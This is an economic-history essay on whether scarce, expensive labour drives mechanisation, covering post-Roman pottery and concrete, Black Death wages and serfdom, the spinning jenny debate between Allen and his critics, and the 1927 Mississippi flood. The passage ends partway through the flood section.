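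A loss of trade can end the use of a skill such as throwing pots on a wheel. Suppose a full-time potter can make 5,000 pots a year and each household buys ten, so the potter needs 500 households within reach to sell them all. If the roads become dangerous, coins stop circulating and only 50 households can still get to the market, the potter sells 500 pots and has to farm for a living. Families can then shape a few rough pots by hand in winter, when they have little other work. Once the last full-time potters die without apprentices, people can still see from old Roman pots what to make, but not how to centre the clay or how fast to turn it.

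Ignorance alone cannot explain why potters in Britain lost the wheel, because potters in the Rhineland went on using it and some of their methods could have crossed the sea. Britons also imported a few wheel-made pots. One of them, a plain bottle that a Roman peasant would have thought unremarkable, was among the treasures in the early seventh-century royal burial at Sutton Hoo in East Anglia. The same grave held superb gold jewellery made in Britain, set with garnets and patterned glass. Goldsmiths kept or acquired skills much more demanding than using a potter's wheel because kings still paid for them.

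The potter's wheel came back into use when markets returned. By about 700, England had trading towns at London and Southampton, silver coins, and a substantial pottery industry at Ipswich. This supports Ward-Perkins's explanation, although the towns also brought more contact with foreign potters, so demand and knowledge probably returned together.

Water mills fared better. Archaeologists have found far fewer from the fifth to ninth centuries than from Roman times, but early medieval documents mention many. People in Ireland, which Rome never ruled, built tidal mills in the seventh century. A mill may have been easier to keep going than a large pottery because everyone nearby needed flour, so local customers were enough.

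### Was Roman concrete really lost?

Roman concrete consisted of lumps of rock or broken brick in a mortar of lime and, in the best versions, volcanic ash. To make lime, workers heated limestone until it gave off carbon dioxide and became quicklime, which they could slake (combine with water) before mixing the mortar. Plain lime mortar hardens slowly by absorbing carbon dioxide from the air. In mortar with volcanic ash, the lime reacts with the ash's silica and alumina to form a strong binder that sets even under water.

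*Hot mixing* (Seymour, Maragh and colleagues, 2023) studied mortar from the city wall of Privernum, near Rome. The mortar contained small white lumps of lime, which earlier researchers had often blamed on poor mixing or badly burned limestone. Seymour and colleagues concluded that the builders had added quicklime directly to the mortar, alone or with slaked lime. This method, called hot mixing because quicklime heats up as it reacts with water, leaves lumps that can later dissolve and fill cracks. They tested this by adding quicklime to modern concrete, which then sealed cracks up to half a millimetre wide. Their mixture contained modern cement and fly ash, so the test showed that the mechanism works but did not reproduce a Roman wall.

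Better evidence of the method came from a building site at Pompeii that workers abandoned when Vesuvius erupted in AD 79. Vaserman and colleagues found that the workers were using quicklime and hot mixing (summarised in Nature Asia, 2025). The site still had piles of premixed dry ingredients. This shows how one crew worked, but it is hard to tell how widespread the method was (Live Science).

The finding also conflicts with the main written source. According to Scientific American, the architect Vitruvius described concrete made with slaked lime in the first century BC. Admir Masic, who worked on both studies, suggests in Archaeology Magazine's *Roman Concrete Ingredients at Pompeii Analyzed* that builders changed their methods in the century between Vitruvius and the eruption. Either way, a medieval reader who followed Vitruvius exactly would not have learned hot mixing. The technique was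 not permanently lost, however, since Seymour and colleagues also cite its use in modern mortars.

Concrete survived the empire in some forms, contrary to the popular story that it vanished and returned only in 1824. In that year Joseph Aspdin, an English bricklayer, patented Portland cement, which is a different binder. *Sustainable Mortars for Application in the Cultural Heritage Field* describes the high-strength Roman mortar as lasting until the Middle Ages. Medieval masons went on burning lime and filling thick walls with rubble and mortar, though often without volcanic ash. In the 1750s, John Smeaton used lime and Italian volcanic ash to build the Eddystone lighthouse off the English coast. It is unclear how much ash-based concrete builders used in the centuries between the empire and Smeaton.

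Western Europe did lose the ability, or at least the occasion, to build with concrete on a Roman scale. Huge vaults and harbours needed rich patrons, large crews and a great deal of volcanic ash. Dilaria, Secco and colleagues (2023) found in *Early exploitation of Neapolitan pozzolan* that builders at Aquileia, at the head of the Adriatic, used ash from the Bay of Naples, so some projects depended on long-distance trade. Where ash was unavailable, builders could use crushed brick, which made a weaker mortar but was good enough for most walls.

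## The Black Death: wages and coercion after mass death

Even if cheap labour holds back machines, a catastrophe that killed most people might make labour expensive. The nearest historical test is the Black Death, the plague that reached Sicily in October 1347 and spread through Europe and the Middle East over the next five years. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) estimates that it killed between 30 and 50 per cent of the population, with an average of 40 per cent across 274 places, mostly in western Europe. England lost about 55 per cent of its people and Italy about 50, while the Low Countries and central Europe lost between 20 and 35.

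The plague left land, livestock, buildings and tools intact. Death rates also varied almost at random between cities. Trento lost 80 per cent of its people and nearby Verona 45 per cent, and Jedwab and colleagues found no link between a city's death rate and its size, density or trade. Historians can therefore be fairly confident that the deaths caused many of the economic changes that followed, although in places such as Normandy the effects of the plague are harder to separate from those of war.

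### What happened to wages

At first, crops stood unharvested and builders stopped work. In England real wages fell by about 20 per cent in two years, because prices rose by 27 per cent while the law held money wages down. In Florence the real wages of unskilled workers rose by 87 per cent between 1348 and 1350, and those of skilled workers by 27 per cent. But the city allowed these rises only for its own workers. It capped the pay of farm labourers in the surrounding countryside, who grew poorer as food prices rose sharply.

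Pay for permanent workers on English lords' own farms barely moved for two decades after the plague, then rose dramatically from the 1370s. Claridge, Delabastita and Gibbs found this in *In-kind Wages and Labour Relations in the Middle Ages* by adding up the cash and goods these workers received between 1270 and 1440. Clark (2016), in *Microbes and Markets*, found a similar delay and reported that real farm wages in the fifteenth century averaged about 64 per cent above their pre-plague level.

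English real wages rose until the middle of the fifteenth century and then fell as the population recovered. The recovery took a long time because plague kept returning for two and a half centuries. England had around 5 million people in 1300 and about 3 million in 1500.

Workers' yearly incomes probably rose less than their daily pay. The historian Ian Blanchard estimated that peasants worked about 264 days a year in the crowded late thirteenth century, but only 200 to 210 after the plague. If so, a 64 per cent rise in the daily wage would have raised yearly earnings by only about 27 per cent. People may have chosen more leisure, but the historian John Hatcher doubts that labourers could find regular work at the recorded rates. The daily rate matters more to an employer considering a machine, because it is the price of the labour the machine would replace.

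Mass death leaves survivors with more land and equipment each, which raises output per person, but a smaller population supports less trade and specialisation, which lowers it. In Spain, both real wages and income per person fell until the end of the fourteenth century. Spain already had plenty of land and few people, so the deaths brought little benefit and badly damaged farming and trade. In England, income per person rose more slowly than wages, probably because trade suffered.

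Jedwab and colleagues estimate the first effect with a formula from the economists David Weil and Joshua Wilde:

income per person after ÷ income before = ((1 − φ) + φ × R<sup>(σ − 1)/σ</sup>)<sup>σ/(σ − 1)</sup>

R is the old population divided by the new one, φ is the share of income that comes from land and other natural resources, and σ measures how easily people can replace land with labour and equipment. If φ is 30 per cent and σ is 2, as Weil and Wilde estimate for poor countries today, halving the population raises income per person by 26 per cent. If a plague killed 40 per cent of people, φ would have to be about 75 per cent for income per person to rise by half. The formula leaves out the damage to trade.

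### Did employers turn to machines?

Some economists trace Britain's industrial revolution to the plague, which they link to high wages in north-western Europe. Rodriguez's draft lists this as a possible explanation. Clark asks whether the Black Death merely changed relative factor prices in England or also made the economy more efficient in the long run. Wages rose and land rents fell, but both would have happened even if the remaining workers had kept using the same methods.

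Landowners' best-known way of saving labour after the plague was to turn ploughland into pasture, which required no machines. A few shepherds could manage land that had needed many ploughmen and reapers. More than 1,300 English villages disappeared between 1350 and 1500, and the areas with the most deserted villages specialised in livestock.

The date when this change began is less certain. According to Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, English exports of wool, both raw and as cloth, fell from 12 million pounds by weight in 1350 to 8.7 million in 1400, and by a further 12 per cent by 1450. Domar acknowledges that these figures leave out smuggling and cloth worn in England. Borsch (2004), in *Thirty Years after Lopez, Miskimin, and Udovitch*, thinks that pasture expanded after the plague and that better-paid peasants bought more cloth. Whenever the change began, survivors of a collapse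 who had plenty of land might also respond to expensive labour by keeping sheep.

Capital may also have become cheaper, which would have lowered the break-even wage for any machine. Returns on English investments backed by land or houses fell sharply after the plague and stayed low into the nineteenth century. But the historian Paul Schmelzing, who collected thousands of interest rates going back to 1200, found no lasting change in their trend at the Black Death. Rates rose for a time in the late fourteenth century, which he attributes to people consuming more and leaving less to lend.

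Historians also disagree about whether the plague started lasting growth. Wages rose in both northern Italy and England, but in northern Italy they fell from the sixteenth century until the nineteenth. Pamuk (2007), in *The Black Death and the origins of the ‘Great Divergence’ across Europe*, finds that wages held up better in England and the Low Countries during the general decline, so a gap opened between the north-west and the rest of the continent after 1450.

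The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth think that higher incomes led people to buy more goods from towns, and that towns were so unhealthy that their growth kept death rates high. This stopped population growth from quickly erasing the income gains. But the effect on towns was modest. Their share of Europe's population rose by only 5 percentage points between 1300 and 1750, compared with 25 between 1750 and 1910.

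Northern Italy had the plague, high wages and, at first, the highest incomes in Europe, but it did not industrialise. In England, about four centuries passed between the plague and the cotton-spinning machines. Scarce labour may have helped bring about industrialisation, but it cannot have been enough by itself.

### Why England's wage controls failed

English landowners quickly turned to the law to limit wages. An ordinance of 1349 and the Statute of Labourers of 1351 forbade employers to pay more than they had paid before the plague. These controls held down money wages effectively in the 1350s but less effectively afterwards.

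Landowners as a group gained from low wages, but a lord with wheat in the field and nobody to cut it would lose the harvest unless he broke the wage limits and offered more than his neighbours. Courts fined workers who left for better pay, but in the historian Samuel Cohn's words, workers "calculated that it was more profitable to risk low fines". Some towns competed openly for newcomers. Orvieto, in central Italy, offered immediate citizenship and ten years without taxes.

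The same competition weakened serfdom, under which peasants owed their lord labour or fees and could not leave without permission. About half of English people were serfs in 1300, around 35 per cent in 1400 and almost none in 1500. The historian Mark Bailey studied 28 manors and concluded that serfdom there declined mainly because peasants moved away, rather than because they rebelled or lords formally freed them. Some lords elsewhere tried to enforce the old dues, which helped provoke the Peasants' Revolt of 1381.

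### Free land, free peasants and idle landowners

Domar uses a simple model to explain why lords had good reason to try force. Suppose good land is free, and a peasant family can grow ten sacks of grain a year and needs five to live. To hire the family, a landowner must offer ten sacks, since it can earn that much on its own. But the family would produce only ten sacks for him, so he would make nothing. If the government forbids the family to leave, he can take up to five sacks.

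Domar concludes that a society can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work, but never all three. Colonial New England had free land and free farmers, but few landlords who lived off other people's work. Where land is scarce, landlords can live on rent from free peasants, because families have nowhere else to go. Where land is plentiful, a landowning class that does not work needs forced labour, unless the government can collect enough tax from free farmers to support that class.

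Domar's main example is Russia. From the late fifteenth century, Moscow fought long wars against its neighbours and could not pay for its armies from taxes. It gave its soldiers land instead, expecting them to live off the peasants on it. The conquest of the Volga region, which began in 1552, opened up better soil. Peasants left the central districts, and magnates lured others away from the soldiers' estates. The peasants had been free before 1550, but under pressure from the soldiers the government gradually took away their right to move, and a century later they were serfs.

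Domar acknowledged that the model does not predict when a government will use force. He found it of "little value" in explaining England, where labour became scarce after 1348 but serfdom did not revive. He guessed that landlords who had lost most of their peasants wanted workers to move freely and those who had lost few did not, so the landlords could not unite behind a policy.

A later model by Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky includes the worker's alternatives. A labour shortage makes forced labour more valuable to a lord, but it also makes running away more attractive, because other employers will pay more. Which effect is stronger depends partly on whether workers have somewhere to go. England and the Low Countries had more towns than eastern Europe, where lords imposed or tightened serfdom after 1500 and kept it until the nineteenth century.

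Eastern serfdom came at least 150 years after the Black Death, so scarce labour was probably only part of the cause. Western demand for Polish and Baltic grain made forced labour more profitable, and rulers who relied on nobles for soldiers had to give the nobles what they wanted. Klein and Ogilvie tested Domar's idea on Bohemia, in today's Czech Republic, and found that economic conditions helped shape serfdom there, alongside politics.

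### Egypt: landlords who held together

In *The Black Death in Egypt and England*, Borsch compares the two countries because their farming economies were roughly the same size before the plague. English lords lived on their estates, noticed when fields lay empty and competed for workers. Egyptian landlords were soldiers and officials of the Mamluk state, and a bureaucracy managed their scattered lands for them. They often had to exchange these lands and could not leave them to their children. No landlord had much to gain by attracting peasants to a particular village, so the landlords acted together and refused to lower rents.

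In Egypt, peasants fled to the cities, and the irrigation system slowly collapsed. Canals and dykes need about the same upkeep however many people live beside them. If a district needs 1,000 of its 5,000 workers to clear its canals each year, the death of half the workers raises that share from one in five to two in five, and the survivors have less time for their crops. English fields depended on rain, so farmers could abandon the worst land and keep the best. Egypt's farm revenue fell from about nine million dinars to little more than one million over a century and a half.

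Borsch also thinks that Egyptian wages fell in the mid-fifteenth century while grain became more expensive. The evidence on wages is less clear than the evidence that farms were ruined. Pamuk and Shatzmiller, in *Plagues, Wages, and Economic Change in the Islamic Middle East, 700–1500*, argue that the Black Death and the slow recovery after it helped keep wages in Egypt and Iraq above subsistence. Jedwab and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that real wages in Cairo fell between about 1350 and 1450, but they also mention the Egyptian historian al-Maqrizi's complaints that workers were scarce and expensive. Skilled workers in the cities may have done well for a time even as the farms failed.

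### Would the survivors' labour be cheap?

If a catastrophe killed 99 per cent of people today, about 80 million would survive. If the population then grew at a steady annual rate g, it would reach one billion, roughly the world's population in 1800, after ln(1,000/80) ÷ ln(1 + g) years.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Years from 80 million to one billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent | 139 | 506 |
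| 1 per cent | 70 | 254 |
| 2 per cent | 35 | 128 |

The slowest growth rate in the table, about 0.4 per cent a year, is close to that of China's population from the late fourteenth century to the nineteenth. Growth might not start at once, since England still had fewer people 150 years after the plague than before it. Labour could therefore be scarce relative to land for centuries, though it might become plentiful much sooner in some places, because survivors would gather on the best land. A valley with room for four times its first settlers would fill up in 139 years at 1 per cent annual growth, unless people could move elsewhere.

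However, plentiful land does not guarantee high wages. Weil and Wilde's formula, with φ at 75 per cent and σ at 2, implies that the death of 99 per cent of people would make the survivors sixty times richer. With σ at 0.6, a value Wilde estimated for pre-industrial England, they would be less than seven times richer. Neither result is believable for a collapse, since no family could farm a hundred times as much land, and the formula assumes that people keep the same tools, skills and trade. For a plague that killed 40 per cent, the two values of σ give similar results.

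Enough smiths, millers and ploughmen survived the Black Death to train the next generation, and most of their equipment needed no distant factory. After a collapse, a farmer might have unlimited land but no working tractor and no ox. If that farmer can grow only four sacks of grain with a hoe, nobody will pay the farmer ten sacks to do it. Even if workers were scarce, a machine could then cost many years' wages, because few smiths would remain to build it and few customers would share the cost of designing it.

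Masters might also keep workers from receiving the gains. In the *End Notes* to What We Owe The Future, MacAskill estimates that around 10 to 20 per cent of people were enslaved in many farming societies, though he admits this involves guesswork. A collapse could produce the conditions in Domar's model, with empty land and armed men who want others to feed them. These men's power would depend on whether people could escape to a rival settlement that would take them in.

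Forced labour would weaken the incentive to buy machines, but might not remove it. A master short of workers could use a mill to free some of them for the fields, and would gain the extra crops they grew. The workers would have little left to spend, so a weaver or toolmaker would have fewer buyers than in fifteenth-century England, where peasants bought more cloth.

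## Britain: did high wages bring the spinning machines?

English wages fell less than most in the centuries after the Black Death, and by the eighteenth century English labour was unusually expensive compared with equipment. The economic historian Robert Allen thinks this is why the Industrial Revolution happened in Britain. Merchants and Mechanics' *Why Did the Industrial Revolution Happen in Britain in the Eighteenth Century?* (2017) summarises his argument. High wages and cheap coal meant that British firms could profit from machines that used capital and fuel in place of workers. The same machines would have lost money where wages were lower, so people there had little reason to invent them.

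Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, compared countries by dividing a building labourer's wage by the yearly cost of using capital goods. He calculated that cost from the prices of labour, iron, bricks and softwood, the interest rate, and an allowance for wear. At the end of the Middle Ages the ratio was about the same in England and France. After 1600 it rose in England and fell in France, and by the eighteenth century the English ratio was up to two and a half times the French one. Allen's only figure for India, from Pune in 1819, is lower still. He later credited England's high wages to a trade boom that Britain's imperial policies had created.

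### How the jenny worked

A woman at a spinning wheel turned the wheel with her right hand and held the roving, a loose rope of cotton, in her left. She drew her left hand away from the spindle to thin the roving, then moved that hand sideways so that the cotton slipped off the spindle's tip at every turn and became twisted. Then she let the finished yarn wind onto the spindle.

James Hargreaves, an illiterate handloom weaver from a poor part of Lancashire, tried to work several wheels at once by holding all the threads in one hand. He failed because the spindles lay flat. According to a story that may not be true, he then saw an overturned wheel go on spinning with its spindle upright. In his jenny, belts from a single wheel turned a row of upright spindles. The rovings ran across the frame from a row of pins on the other side. The spinner slid a clamped bar to draw them out, turned the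 wheel to twist them, and pushed the bar back to wind up the yarn. Hargreaves's specification, transcribed in The National Archives' *Spinning Jenny*, describes another bar that guided the threads into position for winding.

None of this needed new science. Hargreaves spent about three years getting the parts to work together, with money from Robert Peel, a small farmer and cloth merchant. Allen thinks the work can hardly have cost more than £500. The first jennies had 12 spindles, but 24 soon became standard in cottages and 80 in workshops.

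Britain reportedly had 20,070 spinning jennies by 1788. France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all in factories with state support. The French knew about the machine by 1771, when John Holker, an English exile who had become a French inspector of manufactures, sent his son to Lancashire for one. The government encouraged people to use copies, but French cottage spinners did not buy them.

### What a jenny earned

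A 24-spindle jenny cost about 70 shillings (840 pence) in England, while a spinning wheel rarely cost more than one shilling. Allen had found prices only for workshop jennies, so he halved them. He took wages from Arthur Young, an English writer on farming who reported spinners' pay in the late 1780s. By Young's figures, a full day's spinning earned 6.25 pence in England and 9 sous in France.

Allen's typical spinner worked 250 days a year but only 40 per cent of each day, which makes 100 full days. He assumed that a jenny tripled her output per hour, and that she spun the same amount as before in a third of the time. She therefore saved 67 days' work a year. The jenny lasted ten years, and repairs cost a tenth of its price each year. For repairs he relied on figures for a similar hand-operated machine in India in the 1950s. The return, r, is the interest rate at which the savings over ten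 years are worth exactly the price of the jenny:

price = sum, for t = 1 to 10, of (daily wage × days saved − repairs) / (1 + r)<sup>t</sup>

| | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a jenny | 840 pence | 2,800 sous |
| Wage for a full day | 6.25 pence | 9 sous |
| Days' wages needed to buy a jenny | 134 | 311 |
| Yearly saving after repairs | 333 pence | 320 sous |
| Return | 38 per cent | 2.5 per cent |
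| Break-even daily wage at 15 per cent interest | 3.8 pence | 12.6 sous |

Other investments paid about 15 per cent, so on these figures the jenny was an excellent purchase in England and a bad one in France. When Allen varied the hours worked and the gain in output, the return ranged from 12 to 59 per cent in England, and from a loss to just over 15 per cent in France.

For India, Allen calculated a return of minus 5.2 per cent, so ten years of savings would have repaid only about three-quarters of the price. The figure is much less certain because he had no Indian price for a jenny and no wages for Indian women. He estimated the price from the general cost of capital goods and assumed that women earned half as much as men.

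The same figures support Allen's argument about invention. At 15 per cent interest, the savings from a jenny were worth about £3.50 more than it cost an English buyer, so 145 buyers would together have gained enough to cover £500 of development. Each French buyer would have lost money, so no number of them could have covered it. Allen argues that the Dutch Republic, which also had high wages, did not develop spinning machines because it lacked a cotton industry. He is less convincing on China. He says the hemp-spinning machine was never generally adopted there, but Wang Zhen described it as common in the hemp districts of the north.

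It is harder to show that the prospect of profit motivated Hargreaves. Rioters destroyed his machines, and his lawyer advised him that he could not enforce his patent because he had already sold jennies, so he can have received little of the gain. Demand for a spinning machine also evidently existed a generation before anyone met it. Lewis Paul and John Wyatt were said to have spent £50,000 to £60,000 on an unsuccessful roller machine in the 1740s, a hundred times what the jenny cost.

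### Why steam engines paid first at coal mines

The profitability of Newcomen's wasteful engine depended on the price of fuel, much as the jenny's depended on wages. Suppose a mine spends £500 a year on horses to work its pumps. An engine would burn 1,000 tons of coal a year and cost £150 in interest and repairs. At a colliery with poor coal worth only a shilling a ton, the fuel costs £50 and the engine saves £300 a year. At a tin mine that has to pay ten shillings a ton, the fuel costs £500 and the total is £150 a year more than the horses cost.

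Newcomen's engine also suited mines because its piston moved up and down, which was good for pumping but not for turning machinery (Malm 2013, *The Origins of Fossil Capital*). Household demand had opened Britain's coal mines, and in 1800 households still burned between half and two-thirds of the coal.

Once engines were in use, engineers could improve them. If a better engine burned only 250 tons, the tin mine's fuel bill would drop to £125 and the engine would save it £225 a year. Allen makes a similar argument about cotton. By 1850 Crompton's mule was worth installing in many countries. But it combined Hargreaves's jenny with Arkwright's rollers, and Allen thinks the jenny could have got started only in Britain. On this view, high wages and cheap coal were necessary for the early, inefficient machines but much less important for later ones.

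### Would a spinner have worked less?

Allen's typical spinner buys an expensive machine and uses it for only 33 full days a year. Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese found this implausible in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution* (2011). They kept all his other figures but assumed the spinner would keep working 100 days a year and sell three times as much yarn. The return rose to 139 per cent in England and 54 per cent in France, so the jenny would have been a very good purchase in both countries. They concluded that the price of labour relative to capital could not explain why the jenny spread in England but not in France.

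Their calculation assumes that the spinner can sell the extra yarn at the old price. That is reasonable for the first buyers, when most yarn still came from spinning wheels, but the price would have dropped as more people bought jennies. Their later paper, *The spinning jenny and the guillotine* (Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese, 2014), argued that a jenny was profitable only above a minimum output, so consumer demand and the distribution of income may have mattered too. By their 2011 formula, an English spinner needed about 20 full days of work a year to earn a 15 per cent return on a jenny, and a French spinner about 47.

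Replying to later critics in *Spinning their Wheels*, Allen (2018) accepted that it was more realistic to assume a spinner would have produced more yarn, but pointed out that someone also had to card the extra cotton (comb it into rovings) and reel the extra yarn. When he included this work, the jenny was again profitable in England but not in France.

This makes such a difference because, by his figures, a pound of cotton yarn took about 2.07 days to make by hand, and only one of those days was spent spinning. A jenny that tripled the speed of spinning would cut the total to 1.40 days, so a woman who did every task herself would produce only 48 per cent more. If she worked 100 days a year, her return on the jenny would be about 22 per cent in England. In France, ten years of extra earnings would repay only half the jenny's price.

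But a spinner did not have to do all the carding herself. If her children could do it and had no other paid work, she would lose very little income to the extra carding, and the return would move back towards the higher estimates. The jenny's profitability in France therefore depends on how families divided the work, which the calculation cannot show.

### How much did hand spinners earn?

In 2015 Allen also argued that rising pay for spinners explained why the machines appeared when they did. In his series, their pay rose from 6 pence a day in 1700 to 8 in 1750 and 12 in the early 1770s. The series relied on a handful of figures, mostly from pamphleteers and travellers.

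In 2019 Humphries and Schneider seriously challenged the series in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*. They collected about 2,550 records of spinners' pay from merchants' accounts, workhouses, spinning schools, letters and official wage lists, as well as the kinds of source that Allen had used. Most spinners earned 3 to 4 pence a day. The average was 3.7 pence in the 1750s, 3.2 in the 1760s and 4.5 in the 1770s. After allowing for differences in fibre, source and type of worker, they found that pay rose by only 0.3 per cent a year. Their figures are weakest for the 1760s, when they matter most, because they had only 26 records from that decade and only two of those were for cotton.

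Pay for spinning could have been low even when demand for yarn was strong. Manufacturers who needed more yarn could send their wool to more distant villages, or to workhouses, instead of raising pay. In Suffolk they met once a year to agree on what they would pay. Allen doubts that employers had this much power everywhere, citing Witney in Oxfordshire, where 60 to 80 blanket makers were buying yarn.

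Allen replied that the new records fitted what he had always assumed, which was that the typical spinner worked 40 per cent of full time and so earned 3.2 pence a day, not the full-time wage of 8 pence. He also objected that women in workhouses and pupils in spinning schools were slower than ordinary spinners. That objection does not account for the cash book of Thomas Griggs, an Essex cloth manufacturer, which lists payments to 69 spinners in 1758 and 1759. They averaged 3.4 pounds of wool a week, while Allen's full-time spinner would have produced about six.

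The two sides therefore agree about what a typical spinner took home but disagree about how long she worked for it. The best evidence would be the time it took to spin a pound of cotton. Richard Guest, a historian of the cotton trade writing in 1823, put the cost of spinning a pound in 1760 at 9 pence. Allen divided this by what a woman could earn in a day as a servant and got 1.09 days per pound. Humphries and Schneider replied in *Losing the Thread* that Guest also said three adults needed 14 days to prepare and spin 12 pounds. If half of their time went on spinning, each spinner made 0.57 pounds a day, or one pound every 1.75 days.

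Allen also cited an 1899 American government report that put the time to spin a pound by hand at 1.15 days, but the report did not name its sources, and hardly anyone in the United States can still have been spinning cotton by hand by then. Thomas Jefferson's records show that the enslaved women who spun for him under close supervision produced about half a pound of cotton a day. Half a pound a day seems the better estimate for cotton, though none of these sources is a good sample of Lancashire's cottage spinners.

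The jenny could still have paid if spinners were slow and earned 3.5 pence for a full day. In Allen's original formula, the saving depends on a spinner's yearly earnings, so a low daily wage matters less if she works more days. At 3.5 pence a day, the return is 29 per cent if she works 150 full days a year, but 12 per cent if she works 100, which is slightly too low to justify buying a jenny. Humphries and Schneider think many spinners worked full time whenever they could get fibre, which would make the jenny more likely to have paid.

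Their findings weaken Allen's explanation of the timing more. The price per pound is the cost that matters to a merchant who pays by the pound, and with 1,726 further records they found no rise in it around 1760. Allen has also dropped the 12 pence figure from his graph, giving no reason. Without it, spinners' pay in his own series is flat from 1750 to 1779, when Hargreaves, Arkwright and Crompton invented their machines.

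Humphries and Schneider suggest other reasons to mechanise. Hand spinners were slow and their yarn was uneven, and a factory could employ women and children at low wages under supervision. Allen answers that women's low wages could not have been a reason to buy a jenny, since women operated both the jenny and the wheel, and the less they earned, the less a jenny saved. His answer is right for the jenny but weaker for any machine that let a child do an adult's work, because its owner gains more when children's wages are low.

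### Were builders' wages lower too?

The historian Judy Stephenson questioned the wage figures used to compare Britain with the rest of Europe. According to Allen, she argued in 2017 that the usual figures for London builders were what contractors charged their clients, and that the workers received up to 30 per cent less. Allen replied that his figure for craftsmen matched what the better-paid craftsmen in her records earned. Including the lower-paid craftsmen would reduce it by 8 per cent, and similar reasoning would reduce the figure for labourers by 17 per cent. He added that many builders were paid piece rates and may have earned more than either series shows.

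Even cutting English wages by the full 30 per cent would not remove the gap with France. Allen's comparison uses wages from southern English towns, not London. Because he counts labour as half the cost of making capital goods, the cut would also make English capital cheaper, and the ratio of wages to capital costs would fall by only 16 per cent. Where the gap is widest, the English ratio would be about twice the French one instead of almost two and a half times.

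### Low-wage counties with good metalworkers

In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023) compared the growth of the textile industry in 41 English counties between the 1760s and the 1830s. They found that industry grew in counties that began with low wages and many workers with mechanical skills, especially in metalworking. This is the opposite of what one might expect if expensive labour brought machines. Among the many other possible causes they tested, literacy, banks and closeness to coal explained little. An earlier version, *Roots of the Industrial Revolution* (2015), found that water power also had little effect.

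This result is awkward for Allen but does not refute him, because it comes from comparing counties within one country, while he compares different countries. Suppose a pound of yarn takes a day to spin by hand, or a tenth of a day on a good machine, with the machine itself adding a penny to the cost. Where a day's work costs 8 pence, the machine cuts the cost of a pound from 8 pence to 1.8. Where a day's work costs 4 pence, it cuts the cost from 4 pence to 1.4. The machine saves more in the high-wage county, but the mill in the low-wage county makes cheaper yarn and can undercut its rival anywhere in England. Low wages will therefore attract mills once machines can spin more cheaply than hand spinners in every county.

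The early machines were not very good, and the period Kelly and colleagues study includes both the first jennies and the large mills of the 1830s. So their results are better evidence of where industry grew than of what prompted the first inventions. But Hargreaves came from one of the poorer districts and built his jenny there.

Mechanical skill is the more important part of Kelly and colleagues' finding. A carpenter could make a jenny, but rollers, gears and engines needed people who could shape metal accurately and repair the machines when they broke. Allen does not deny that England had many such people, but he thinks the English became interested in machines because machines were profitable, so the skills were partly a result of high wages. However, the counties that Kelly and colleagues studied already had skilled workers before most of the mills existed. The textile machines are therefore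 unlikely to have created the skills, although older trades such as watchmaking may have done so.

### Why the mills changed from water to steam

Most British cotton mills kept using water wheels for at least forty years after 1784, when Watt patented an engine that could turn machinery. In *Fossil Capital*, Andreas Malm argues that water was still plentiful, and consistently cheaper than steam, when the mills switched to steam between about 1825 and 1848. He rejects the usual explanation that they had run out of good rivers. Engineers had proposed large reservoirs that would have supplied even more power, but the mill owners would not cooperate to build and share them.

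Malm concludes that mill owners chose steam because it gave them more power over their workers. A water mill has to stand beside a suitable river. If the river is far from a town, the owner has to attract workers and may struggle to replace any who leave or strike. A steam mill can stand in a town full of people looking for work. It can also run at the same hours every day, while a dry summer slows a water wheel.

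The mill owners could have had both motives, since a strike or an idle week costs money. A water wheel that produces cheaper power can still be the more expensive choice if its owner has to build houses for the workers and loses production in every drought. On that reading, Malm's finding is about the full cost of labour, not just wages. But it does show that cheap coal didn't make cotton-spinning profitable, since the industry was already the most advanced in the world when it ran mainly on water.

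### What remains of the wage explanation

Allen's best evidence is the price of a jenny in days of work, which was 134 in England and 311 in France. That gap would have discouraged French buyers under almost any assumptions, even if it did not make the jenny a loss for all of them. It also fits the fact that English cottagers bought thousands of jennies and French cottagers bought very few. Other explanations fit too, including a smaller market for cheap cotton in France and fewer people there who could maintain the machines.

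The evidence that high wages led to the invention of spinning machines is weaker than the evidence that they encouraged adoption. Spinners' pay did not jump before the 1760s, attempts to mechanise spinning had begun decades earlier, and the counties that industrialised were not the ones with the highest wages. High wages may have made it more rewarding to develop a clumsy first machine, but someone also needed the skill to build it, and the newest evidence suggests that this skill mattered more than Allen thought.

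Even the comparison with France is provisional. Allen's French wages come largely from Arthur Young, and Humphries and Schneider have shown that English observers like him tended to overstate what English spinners earned. If Young overstated French pay by the same proportion, a French spinner would still have had to work more than twice as many days as an English spinner to buy a jenny. If he was wrong about only one of the two countries, the gap could be much wider or almost disappear. Humphries and Schneider collected figures for what employers actually paid English spinners, but nobody has yet done the same for French spinners.

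## Modern farming: what happened when workers left, and why horses stayed

England and France differed in so many ways that historians may never isolate the effect of wages on the spread of the spinning jenny. Economists can get closer to an experiment by comparing places that suddenly lost workers with similar places that did not. Many of the best cases come from farming, because farm censuses counted the machines and animals in each district, and floods, wars and changes in the law removed workers for reasons that had little to do with machines.

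### The Mississippi flood of 1927

Cotton planters on the lower Mississippi relied on Black labourers and sharecroppers, who worked a plot in return for part of the crop. These workers were cheap partly because white landowners had made it hard for them to leave. Southern laws barred planters from hiring each other's workers and made it a crime to be jobless and homeless. In 1927 the river broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. The Red Cross put refugees in camps that powerful local planters in effect controlled. Guards beat people who tried to get out, and planters could apply to have their workers sent back, but many families still left for good.

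*When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) compares 163 flooded and unflooded counties within the same states: Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee. Before the flood, the Black share of the population had been changing in much the same way in both groups. Between 1920 and 1930 it fell by 14 per cent in a fully flooded county relative to an unflooded one, and the gap was still there decades later.

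Planters did not mechanise at once. In 1930 there was no clear difference in the value of farm equipment between flooded counties and the others. By 1940 it had risen by 46 to 81 per cent in flooded counties relative to the others, depending on which geographical differences the comparison allows for. Tractors accounted for very little of this increase, since flooded counties had gained only about one extra tractor for every 25 farms. They had also gained 17 to 20 per cent more mules and horses, so animals replaced some of the missing people first. Flooded counties did not drop below the others in mules and horses until the 1950s.

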